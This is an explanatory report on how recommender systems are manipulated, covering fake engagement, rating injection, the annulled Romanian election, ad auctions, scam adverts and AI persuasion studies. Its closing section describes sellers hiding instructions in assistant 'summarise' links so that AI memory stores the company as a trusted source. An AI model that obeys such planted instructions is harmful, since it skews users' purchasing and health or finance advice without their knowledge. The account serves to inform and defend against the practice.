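Experiments on individual users' feeds miss how creators and politicians adapt because too few people take part to affect what creators earn. If a politician has 500,000 followers and 50 of them have an extension that hides hostile posts, the politician loses at most 0.01% of the audience for an attack. In the toxicity experiment, the services selected equally toxic posts for the two groups before the extension hid any.

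Hron and colleagues point out that operators can't easily assign creators to separate versions of a ranking in their own tests, and that creators often take time to respond. One partial solution is to change the ranking for a whole country or language, since creators and their audiences mostly share one, and then give creators time to adapt.

### AI content made for reach

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to adapt by trial and error. Suppose one video in 1,000 goes viral and earns $200, and the rest earn nothing. The average video then earns 20 cents, so a creator who spends $50 on each video loses money, while one who spends 5 cents makes an average profit of 15 cents per video. The second creator doesn't need to know in advance what the ranking rewards, because making thousands of videos will reveal it.

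*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI-generated images or video, far more than on Instagram. Accounts that specialised in automated production had posted over 80% of TikTok's AI-generated results.

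Kapwing, a company that sells video tools, tested recommendations instead and found that 21% of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed a new account were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. In a later test, 59% of the videos in a new TikTok account's feed were low-quality AI content, or "slop", as Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. New accounts have almost no history, so these figures may not apply to established users. They also don't show whether existing creators changed their work or new ones arrived.

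Payments add to the incentive. According to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, or about $185 each on average. Shopifreaks' *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation into creators who post AI-generated political material in American and Australian Facebook groups. One woman in West Java posted questions about Islam in groups devoted to the politician Pauline Hanson and the activist Charlie Kirk. She said she didn't follow overseas politics. She also said creators use Indonesian chat groups to trade tips about which Facebook groups pay best. Her case suggests that political hostility in a feed can come from people with no political aim.

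*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a service funded by advertising. The service does best by recommending some posts that viewers would be better off skipping, because the views encourage creators to keep producing. An investigator who finds unwanted posts in a feed therefore shouldn't assume that the recommender has misjudged the user.

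Researchers can use changes in payment rules to measure how much money matters to creators. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music in December 2026. Researchers could compare uploads of AI music with uploads of other AI videos before and after the change. If AI music declines relative to the other videos while YouTube leaves the ranking alone, payment was probably a large part of why creators uploaded it. If it doesn't decline, creators may be earning money elsewhere, or the views may be enough for them.

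## Detecting fake engagement and coordinated accounts

Creators who adapt to a ranking still need real people to respond to their work, but anyone can buy responses. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes how a Czech newsroom paid less than three euros for 1,000 likes on a TikTok video of a cat. The likes arrived within ten minutes.

Fake engagement can affect a ranking in several ways. Injected ratings change an item's average and can distort a recommender's estimates of which users have similar tastes. Purchased views and likes raise the totals that some rankings use directly, and they enter the data used to train models that predict engagement. A network of accounts that all comment on the same videos can make a product or a politician look popular enough that real people join in. Those people's responses are genuine, so they remain in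 the system after the platform deletes the fake accounts.

### How a few ratings gain influence

If a kettle has 50 honest ratings averaging 3.2 stars and its maker adds ten fake five-star ratings, the average rises to (50 × 3.2 + 10 × 5) / 60 = 3.5. The same ten ratings would raise a new product's average far more and barely change an established product's.

| Honest ratings, averaging 3.2 | Average after ten false fives |
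|---|---|
| 5 | 4.40 |
| 50 | 3.50 |
| 500 | 3.24 |

A gain of 0.3 stars matters more if people tend to try whatever has a high rating. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulate this with a standard rule in which an item's chance of attracting the next user is proportional to exp(β × displayed rating). At their middle setting of β = 2.5, the extra 0.3 stars make the kettle e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as likely to attract someone as a kettle whose rating hasn't changed. If 100 real buyers then give it an average of 3.2, its rating falls back to 3.31, but only after the maker has made those 100 sales.

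Their simulation has 50 items and one malicious reviewer, whose only ratings are five stars for the worst item and one star for the best. When there are no earlier reviews, these two ratings noticeably distort the items' ratings and can move the worst item up many places. The damage is much smaller when each item already has two honest reviews, and close to negligible when it has five or ten. The damage also shrinks if some users prefer items with low ratings, and most of that reduction appears once a tenth of users do.

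Fujisaki and Yang report that the two-rating attack does more harm than one that pushes many items' ratings up or down, because the broad attack partly evens out the rating differences that attract users. They have not yet published the figures for that comparison. If the result holds, a detector that looks for accounts with long, strange histories will miss some of the most harmful reviewers, and new items need the closest monitoring.

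### Profile injection

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how someone will rate an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Profile injection, also called shilling, exploits this by adding fake users. Each fake profile gives the target item a very high rating, or a very low one if the aim is to hurt a competitor. The profile's other ratings are meant to make it resemble a real user, and researchers classify attacks by how the attacker chooses those ratings.

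| Type | Ratings of other items | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Arbitrary scores | Opinions unrelated to anyone else's |
| Average | Each item's average score | Closer agreement with the crowd than real people show |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for very popular items | Many accounts that share the same bestsellers and the same obscure target |
| Segment | Top scores for items that a chosen audience likes | A jump in predictions for that audience only |

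Suppose a shop predicts what Nora will think of a kettle by averaging the ratings of the 20 customers most similar to her. If 12 of them are real and give it 3 stars, and 8 are fakes that give it 5, the prediction is (12 × 3 + 8 × 5) / 20 = 3.8. The fakes may be a tiny share of the shop's customers, but they are among these 20 because somebody built them to resemble people like Nora. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* finds that common nearest-neighbour methods like this one can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of methods it calls linear is relatively robust.

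### From odd accounts to coordinated groups

An investigator can begin with the accounts one at a time, comparing each account's ratings with everyone else's:

deviation = average of |account's rating − item's average rating|

Real people often disagree with the average rating, so an honest account might score 0.9, meaning its ratings differ from the item averages by a mean of 0.9 stars. A fake profile of the average type might differ by 0.1 stars on 19 items and 1.8 stars on the target, for a score of (19 × 0.1 + 1.8) / 20 ≈ 0.19. Because the fake profile scores lower than the honest account here, a detector should look for unusual agreement as well as unusual disagreement.

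Many fake accounts look ordinary until someone compares them with one another. Investigators can start by comparing when the accounts act. If 300 accounts comment on a video within the same minute, one person may control them all, or 300 people may have just watched the same television debate. Investigators can then check whether the same accounts also act at the same time on days when no event would explain it.

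Shared content is also weak evidence that an account is fake. During Romania's 2024 presidential election, TikTok identified 1,183 accounts that put the same hashtag for candidate Călin Georgescu on every video they posted. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), only 76 of these accounts (about 6%) existed purely to promote him. Most of the others belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily.

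The investigator can then draw a network in which a line joins any two accounts that respond to many of the same items. Suppose a service has a million accounts, each of which comments on 20 of 10,000 equally popular videos. Two unrelated accounts will have an average of 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 videos in common. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so nearly four million pairs would share three or more videos by chance. It's very unlikely that even one pair would share seven by chance. Real videos aren't equally popular, so sharing an obscure one should count for more than sharing a hit.

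Operators also hold technical records that outsiders can't see. Šlerka describes leaked documents from the Romanian investigation, which show that more than 20,000 accounts were registered with email addresses that began with one of two surnames and ended in five random characters, a pattern that thousands of unconnected people would not produce.

The absence of such a pattern is harder to interpret. The Romanian Intelligence Service described another network of 25,000 accounts, none of which shared an internet address, and took this as a sign of deliberate concealment. But 25,000 real supporters in their own homes would mostly have separate addresses too, so this is weak evidence of concealment.

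### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because fake accounts are usually a small minority. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. The detector would flag 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 genuine ones.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
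|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged accounts | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flagged accounts, or 31%, are fake. Deleting every flagged account would remove more than two real users for every fake one.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose it catches 80% of the fake accounts on the detector's list and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. That leaves 3,600 fake accounts and 199 genuine ones, so 95% of the final list is fake. But if the detector uses timing and the check uses hashtags, both will probably flag an enthusiastic fan club. If the check wrongly flagged half of the genuine accounts instead of 2%, the final list would contain 4,975 of them, and only 42% of it would be fake.

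The 90% is also hard to establish because an operator can measure it only on accounts it already knows are fake, which tend to be the easiest to catch. It can check the 31% more directly by having people examine a random sample of the flagged accounts.

The operator's response should depend on how sure it is that an account is fake. A genuine user flagged by mistake loses little if the operator stops counting their likes, but may lose years of messages and contacts if it deletes their account.

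### Fake listeners for AI music

A detector's flags are more often correct where fraud is common. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks get only 1–3% of its streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If a detector with the same error rates examined a set of streams that was 85% fraudulent, 99.8% of the streams it flagged would be fraudulent.

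Streaming services generally pay for music according to how often people play it, so fake plays can take money from other musicians. Fraudsters can avoid attention by using AI to generate a huge number of tracks and spreading the plays across them. Suppose 1,000 automated accounts each play 400 tracks a day. Those 400,000 plays would stand out on one song, but spread across 50,000 AI tracks, they come to only eight plays per track each day.

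The accounts would still look odd, because 400 three-minute tracks take 20 hours to play. The fraudster could instead use 10,000 accounts, each playing a plausible two hours a day. An investigator might then have to rely on the links between accounts and tracks, looking for thousands of accounts that keep playing tracks almost nobody else has heard of. Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and excludes them from its recommendations, so fake plays can't get them recommended there, though the plays may still be worth faking.

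### Troll farms on Facebook

Some coordinated operations hardly need fake engagement, because the ranking system shows their posts to a real audience. In October 2019, Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on troll farms, which are professional groups that work together to post provocative material. Karen Hao described the report in MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election* (2021).

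Troll farms in Kosovo and Macedonia ran about 15,000 Facebook pages with mostly American audiences. Together, the troll-farm pages reached 140 million Americans a month, while Walmart's page, which had the next-largest American audience, reached 100 million. Three-quarters of the people they reached had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's system put the posts in their feeds, for example after a friend had responded. Troll-farm pages aimed at American Christians reached 75 million people a month, 95% of whom followed none of those pages.

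A search for fake likes would probably have missed much of this, since real people were responding to the posts. Investigators were more likely to find it by looking for seemingly independent pages run by the same operators, and for posts copied from elsewhere. Facebook told Hao that it was already investigating the problem when Allen wrote his report, and that it had since set up teams and policies to deal with such networks.

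The numbers are good evidence that recommendation supplied most of the audience. We can infer much less from them about any influence on opinions or votes, because someone who scrolled past a single recycled joke counts towards the 140 million as much as someone who read the pages daily.

### Romania's annulled election

Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. He had polled below 1% in early November. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the scheduled runoff.

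The Romanian Intelligence Service's declassified note attributed Georgescu's rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok. It described a network of 25,000 accounts that had been almost inactive until 11 November. Supporters got instructions from a Telegram channel on which videos, hashtags and emoji to post, and on how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. The note also said that one user had given more than a million euros on TikTok, while Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. TikTok confirmed that, in the month before the vote, this user had paid $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu.

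The note also alleged an advantage unrelated to fake accounts. Georgescu's posts lacked the labels that electoral law required, and TikTok classified many of them as entertainment, so it showed them without the restrictions it placed on political material. Meanwhile, it heavily filtered his rivals' posts.

#### TikTok's accounts of the campaign

TikTok disputed the central claim, telling the European Commission on 7 December 2024 that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. Six days later it said it had detected three covert operations during the election, none run from Russia. Only one promoted Georgescu, and it was based in Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

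These statements appear in *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, who obtained TikTok's documents by subpoena. The report argues that the EU uses its Digital Services Act to suppress conservative speech. The European Commission has said that the law protects free expression while tackling illegal content and risks such as disinformation, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*.

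The committee's chapter on Romania doesn't mention a network that TikTok publicly disclosed. Šlerka found that TikTok reported removing the network's 27,217 accounts in December 2024. A seller of fake engagement ran the network, which promoted both Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, mostly through comments. TikTok may have discovered it after writing to the Commission. Its size is close to the intelligence service's figure of 25,000, but nobody has shown that these are the same accounts.

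The network had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three per account, so its own audience was small. If it had much effect, it was probably because it made Georgescu's posts look popular, which could have raised them in TikTok's ranking or influenced people who read the comments.

#### Who paid for the campaign

Romania's tax authority and journalists found that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for part of the campaign, although others were first suspected. In that part, about 130 influencers with eight million followers between them posted videos about the qualities of a good president. Somebody changed the agreed hashtags, and hundreds of comments supporting Georgescu appeared under the posts. The agency the party hired and the platform that recruited the influencers both deny responsibility.

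The payments explain only the influencers' posts, not the 27,217 accounts, the Telegram channel or the gifts on TikTok. Prosecutors have charged a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, with bribing 265 voters over those gifts. The House committee still treats the payments as evidence that another party funded the whole alleged Russian campaign. Šlerka wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet proved Russian involvement.

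#### Whether it changed votes

Coordination and undisclosed payment broke TikTok's rules, and the payments may have broken the law, but neither is evidence of how many votes changed. The Constitutional Court relied on breaches of electoral rules that, in its view, had denied candidates equal opportunities and made the campaign's funding opaque. It did not try to measure the effect on votes.

| Question | Public evidence |
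|---|---|
| Did fake accounts promote Georgescu? | Yes. TikTok removed 27,217 that promoted him and AUR |
| Did supporters coordinate? | Yes. The Telegram channel gave them instructions |
| Did the campaign use undisclosed payments? | TikTok confirmed payments to accounts promoting him, and the criminal charges concern whether they were bribes |
| Did Russia direct it? | Intelligence services alleged it, and proof was still missing in May 2025 |
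| Did fake engagement raise his position in the ranking? | Outsiders can't tell without TikTok's records |
| Did it change the result? | Nobody has measured this |

Georgescu's TikTok account went from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000 in November, and his videos gained 52 million views in the week of the vote. In a survey of Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, 73% said they had seen material about him often or very often. The timing fits the claim that fake accounts made him popular, but genuine enthusiasm would produce the same growth. Many young Romanians already distrusted mainstream politicians, and the polls may have missed some of his supporters.

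TikTok could estimate the effect on ranking by rerunning its system on the November data without the responses from fake accounts, then comparing how many people would have seen each video with how many actually did. The estimate would be approximate, because real users might have responded differently if the videos had looked less popular. Estimating the effect on votes would take another step, such as comparing people who saw more of these videos with similar people who happened to see fewer.

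#### The position in 2026

The Commission opened a formal investigation into TikTok on 17 December 2024, and it was still open in October 2026. TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to a Commission spokesman quoted by Hodea (2026) in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to limit manipulation, and is also considering other European elections, so a ruling against TikTok would not show that the manipulation decided Romania's vote.

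Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, has urged the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). In a separate matter, the Commission has since reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

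The dispute has also revived within Romania. On 23 November 2026, AUR published a report of more than 400 pages accusing the Constitutional Court, the intelligence services and the Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). AUR has an interest in the outcome, since the network that TikTok removed had promoted the party. Four days later, President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, said that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). He then clarified that he did not mean that Russia had not tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, 2026, *President Dan*).

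### Organised users with defensible aims

Ordinary users also coordinate to influence recommendations, sometimes for reasons many people would support. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, study fans who want more people to hear an underrepresented artist. Each fan adds one of the artist's songs at a carefully chosen position in a playlist, and the recommender later trains on those playlists.

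Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested whether fans could get a song recommended more often by a model that a major music streaming service had released. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as other songs that appeared about as often in that data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, and the losses were spread over many artists.

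Organised users might improve a recommender for others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers a system that neglects people with minority tastes. If enough other users deliberately respond to the neglected items, the system can learn to recommend them to the people who want them. In a simulation with very many participants, recommendations for those people improved significantly and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

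The same methods can harm other users. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) examine recommenders that use the "Not Interested" button to keep unwanted material below a guaranteed level. Using data from a large video service, they found that a coordinated 1% of users could lower the quality of everyone else's rankings by up to 20%, on a measure that mainly rewards placing relevant items near the top. The attackers needed little or no knowledge of the algorithm.

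An invented example shows how so few people could have such an effect. Suppose the system guarantees that users will reject no more than 2% of what they see. Honest users reject 1.5%, but 1% of users reject everything. The overall rejection rate becomes 0.99 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.5%, so the system has to filter everyone's feed more strictly, including feeds that were already within the limit.

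De Toni and colleagues found that the attackers could not use reports alone to suppress material from a chosen group. They propose giving the guarantee to each user separately, which would reduce the damage. In the example, people who reject everything would then mostly affect their own feeds. The operator also wouldn't have to decide who is acting in good faith.

When an operator does have to decide, the pattern of activity won't be enough. Fans promoting a song and supporters promoting a candidate may post at the same times, share the same material and form the same kind of network. An investigator also needs to find out whether a real person is behind each account, whether anyone concealed payments, and whether participants disguised copied material to get past the service's checks. A fan who runs 500 playlists under invented names is claiming the influence of 500 people, whereas a fan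 who rearranges her own playlist is using her own influence, even if she carefully planned it with others.

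## Examining advertisers, sellers and AI shopping advice

Advertisers can pay to get into a personalised feed, so they don't need fake accounts or a popular post. On Facebook and Instagram, an advertiser describes an audience, chooses a goal such as sales or sign-ups, and sets a budget or a bid (the amount it will pay for each result). Meta, which runs both services, holds an auction each time it has a space to fill in someone's feed.

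### How a lower bid can win

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, give the published form of the auction score:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The advert with the highest total value wins. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. According to Instagram, the prediction may use the person's activity on and off Meta's services, and the quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the advert and whether its language is sensational. Meta also often sets the bid for the advertiser, based on the advertiser's budget and goal.

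Suppose a betting site and a bicycle shop both want to reach adults in Sam's town. The betting site bids $10 for each new customer and the shop bids $25. The table compares the two versions of Sam, the gambler and the cyclist, using invented numbers.

| | Bid | Quality | Gambler's chance of responding | Total value, gambler | Cyclist's chance of responding | Total value, cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
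| Betting site | $10 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.21 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Bicycle shop | $25 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 2% | 0.53 |

The betting site wins the space in the gambler's feed with less than half the shop's bid, and it may pay less than the full $10. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of advertising measurement, describes a modified second-price auction in which the winner pays only the minimum needed to win. Here a bid of $6 would have matched the shop's 0.13, so the betting site would pay about $6 for each gambler who signs up.

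The same auction that finds cyclists for the bicycle shop will find people with a gambling problem for the betting site, even though the betting site didn't ask for them. The operator's model needs no variable for vulnerability. It only has to learn that people who watch slot-machine videos at four in the morning sign up more often than others.

A high action rate doesn't show that the advert changed what anyone did. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) gives an example with two users. The first has a 4% chance of buying if she sees the advert and 3% if she doesn't. The second has a 2% chance with the advert and 0.1% without it. An advertiser that bids on the predicted action rate will bid more for the first user, although the advert adds nearly twice as much to the second user's chance of buying. An investigator who wants to know whether adverts drew Sam into gambling therefore needs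 to compare Sam with similar people who didn't see them.

### Skewed delivery without skewed targeting

Outsiders can test how a platform delivers adverts by buying some themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts that had the same target audience but differed in content or budget. When they asked Facebook to maximise clicks, it delivered adverts for different jobs to very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

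The budget also affected who saw the advert. The same advert's audience was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions.

Viewers' reactions can't explain all of the skew. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts differently, which suggests that software had classified the images and predicted who would respond before many people had a chance to. The experiment tested only the researchers' own adverts, so it doesn't show how skewed job adverts are in general.

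Advertisers can exploit the influence that an advert's images have on who sees it. In 2019 Facebook stopped letting employers target job adverts by age or gender, but Nagaraj Rao and Korolova found employers running many adverts that showed people of only one gender. A trucking company that pictures only men may reach mostly men without targeting them, though the pictures alone don't prove that the company intended this.

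In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to adjust how it delivers housing adverts so that the people who see them resemble the audience the advertiser chose. The adjustment doesn't prevent an advertiser from choosing a discriminatory audience, and it doesn't affect which of the people who see an advert feel invited to respond.

The auction can also separate voters by making it more expensive for a campaign to reach its opponents' supporters than its own. *Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (2020) cites a finding that it cost up to three times as much to show conservatives adverts about Bernie Sanders as to show them adverts about Donald Trump.

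The best evidence about harmful adverts comes from real users' feeds. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), 132 Americans let researchers record the adverts they saw on desktop computers for three months. About 10% of the adverts the median participant saw were of kinds that participants especially disliked, such as deceptive adverts and clickbait. Some participants saw more than three times that share. Older people saw more clickbait and deceptive adverts.

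Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of these problematic adverts, so any adult in the US could have seen them. Differences between demographic groups persisted among untargeted adverts, so Meta's delivery must have contributed. The panel was small and left out phones, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

### Scam adverts on Meta's services

Internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025 give the most detailed account of how an operator deals with harmful adverts. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud.

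According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match adverts to people's interests. Under the auction formula, if a widow clicks on an offer of guaranteed investment returns, her estimated action rate for similar offers rises, and they win more of the spaces in her feed. A click made out of curiosity or confusion has the same effect as one made out of interest.

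Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent. If those estimates are accurate, about 800 of them are frauds, and the rule bans none of them. Banning all 1,000 would also remove about 200 honest businesses, so some threshold is unavoidable, but with this one, users bear most of the harm caused by uncertainty.

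Meta charged suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold more to win an auction, a practice called "penalty bids" in the documents. A higher price should reduce the number of people who see a scam, but it may not protect the people most at risk. Suppose a scammer bids $50 per victim and, ignoring quality, needs a total value above $0.10 to win. The advert wins wherever the chance of a response exceeds 0.2%. If the penalty halves the value of the bid, the advert wins only where the chance exceeds 0.4%, so the people it no longer reaches are those who were least likely to fall for it.

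Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he gave no corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that penalty bids had reduced both scam reports and revenue in tests, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

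Meta's record with Chinese advertisers suggests that enforcement can make a large difference. Adverts for scams, illegal gambling and other banned content supplied about 19% of its revenue from China until a dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Other things could also have changed over the same months.

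A Reuters reporter also tested the controls by buying adverts that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% over a year. The adverts reached over 20,000 people.

#### Lawsuits and the European finding

The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam adverts in April 2026, followed by Santa Clara County in May and the state of Rhode Island on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that one advert in the state's complaint claimed Alzheimer's could be reversed within 45 days, and that Meta's public archive of adverts held over 2,000 versions of it. The state also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

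On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam adverts had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to detect the fake accounts behind them. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and make it easier for users to report scams.

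Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million adverts and 16 million accounts linked to scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide revenue, would be more than $12 billion.

The number of scam adverts removed is hard to interpret because it rises both when enforcement improves and when scammers post more. To judge whether users are safer, an investigator would need the share of advert views that go to scams, measured on a random sample, with separate figures for people who have clicked on a scam advert before.

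### Why advertisers' own tests can mislead

Advertisers often run A/B tests to learn which message persuades people. The operator randomly divides users between two adverts, but the delivery algorithm then chooses which users in each half see their assigned advert, so the people who see advert A may differ from those who see advert B. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) use the example of a landscaper who tests an advert about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. They show that divergent delivery, in which the algorithm shows each advert to a different mix of users, can reverse the result. In the invented numbers below, the beauty advert does better with both kinds of user, but the water advert gets a higher click rate overall because the algorithm shows it mostly to nature lovers, who click more on anything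 to do with gardens.

| | Beauty advert | Water advert |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who click | 6% | 5% |
| Craft fans who click | 2% | 1% |
| Audience the algorithm chose, per 1,000 | 200 nature lovers, 800 craft fans | 800 nature lovers, 200 craft fans |
| Clicks in the test | 12 + 16 = 28 | 40 + 2 = 42 |
| Clicks if each advert had reached 500 of each | 30 + 10 = 40 | 25 + 5 = 30 |

The landscaper would conclude that customers care more about saving water, even though both groups prefer the other advert. The landscaper also couldn't correct the error, because the operator reports results by broad categories such as age and gender rather than by the traits the algorithm used.

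Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured the problem in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. They compared the audiences on age, gender and other traits, including the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank adverts. In 22% of comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and they argue that the divergence is intentional and useful because an advertiser usually wants to know how an advert will perform when the algorithm delivers it.

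Lift tests avoid the problem. Meta withholds an advert from a random group of users and compares them with users who are eligible to see it. The algorithm treats both groups alike until the last moment. Across 3,204 lift tests, only 0.16% of comparisons showed a difference of that size. A lift test can therefore measure whether an advert changed the behaviour of the people the algorithm picked, but it can't predict the effect on anyone else.

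Advertisers can reduce divergence in an A/B test by giving both adverts the same goals, budgets, bids, audiences and placements. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way. However, only three of their 181,890 tests met all the conditions, and a search over two years found 17 more. Academics make the same mistake as advertisers. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) is about marketing studies that rely on these tools.

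### Psychological targeting

This problem affects the best-known evidence that adverts work better when they suit a person's character. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers inferred how extraverted or open to experience people were from the pages they had liked, then showed them adverts written to match or clash with that trait. Matching adverts got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

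Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not delivered the adverts at random. If the algorithm showed the matching adverts to people who were already keener on the product, those adverts would have sold more even if the match had no effect. The original study still shows that the combination of message, targeting and delivery sold more, which is what a seller cares about, but it can't show how much of the gain came from appealing to people's personalities.

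The percentages are also relative. If 3 people in 1,000 click on an ordinary advert, a 40% improvement brings that to 4.2. The increase is valuable to a company that buys millions of views, but nearly everyone still ignores the advert.

Experiments that assign messages at random have found smaller benefits from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to the reader's demographic and political details were no more persuasive overall than the others. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), also found that personalisation added little compared with how developers trained and instructed the model.

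Live debate may be different. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had a few personal details about its opponent, and about as persuasive when it didn't.

All three studies concerned opinions rather than purchases, and none used a history of what someone had clicked on at their weakest moments. They give reason to doubt that a personality profile makes an advert irresistible. They don't address the simpler danger that the auction finds people who are already likely to respond, without needing a personality profile.

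### Hidden instructions to AI assistants

People increasingly ask AI assistants what to buy, which makes these assistants recommender systems and gives sellers a reason to influence them. Many assistants now keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that carries over between conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to those notes.

The method relies on links that open an assistant with a request already filled in. A website offers a button for summarising the page. The filled-in request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The user may see only the summary. If she asks the assistant for advice on the same subject weeks later, the saved instruction may influence the answer.

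Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies seemed to be real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security software. Free tools generate such buttons, so a company can add one without any expertise.

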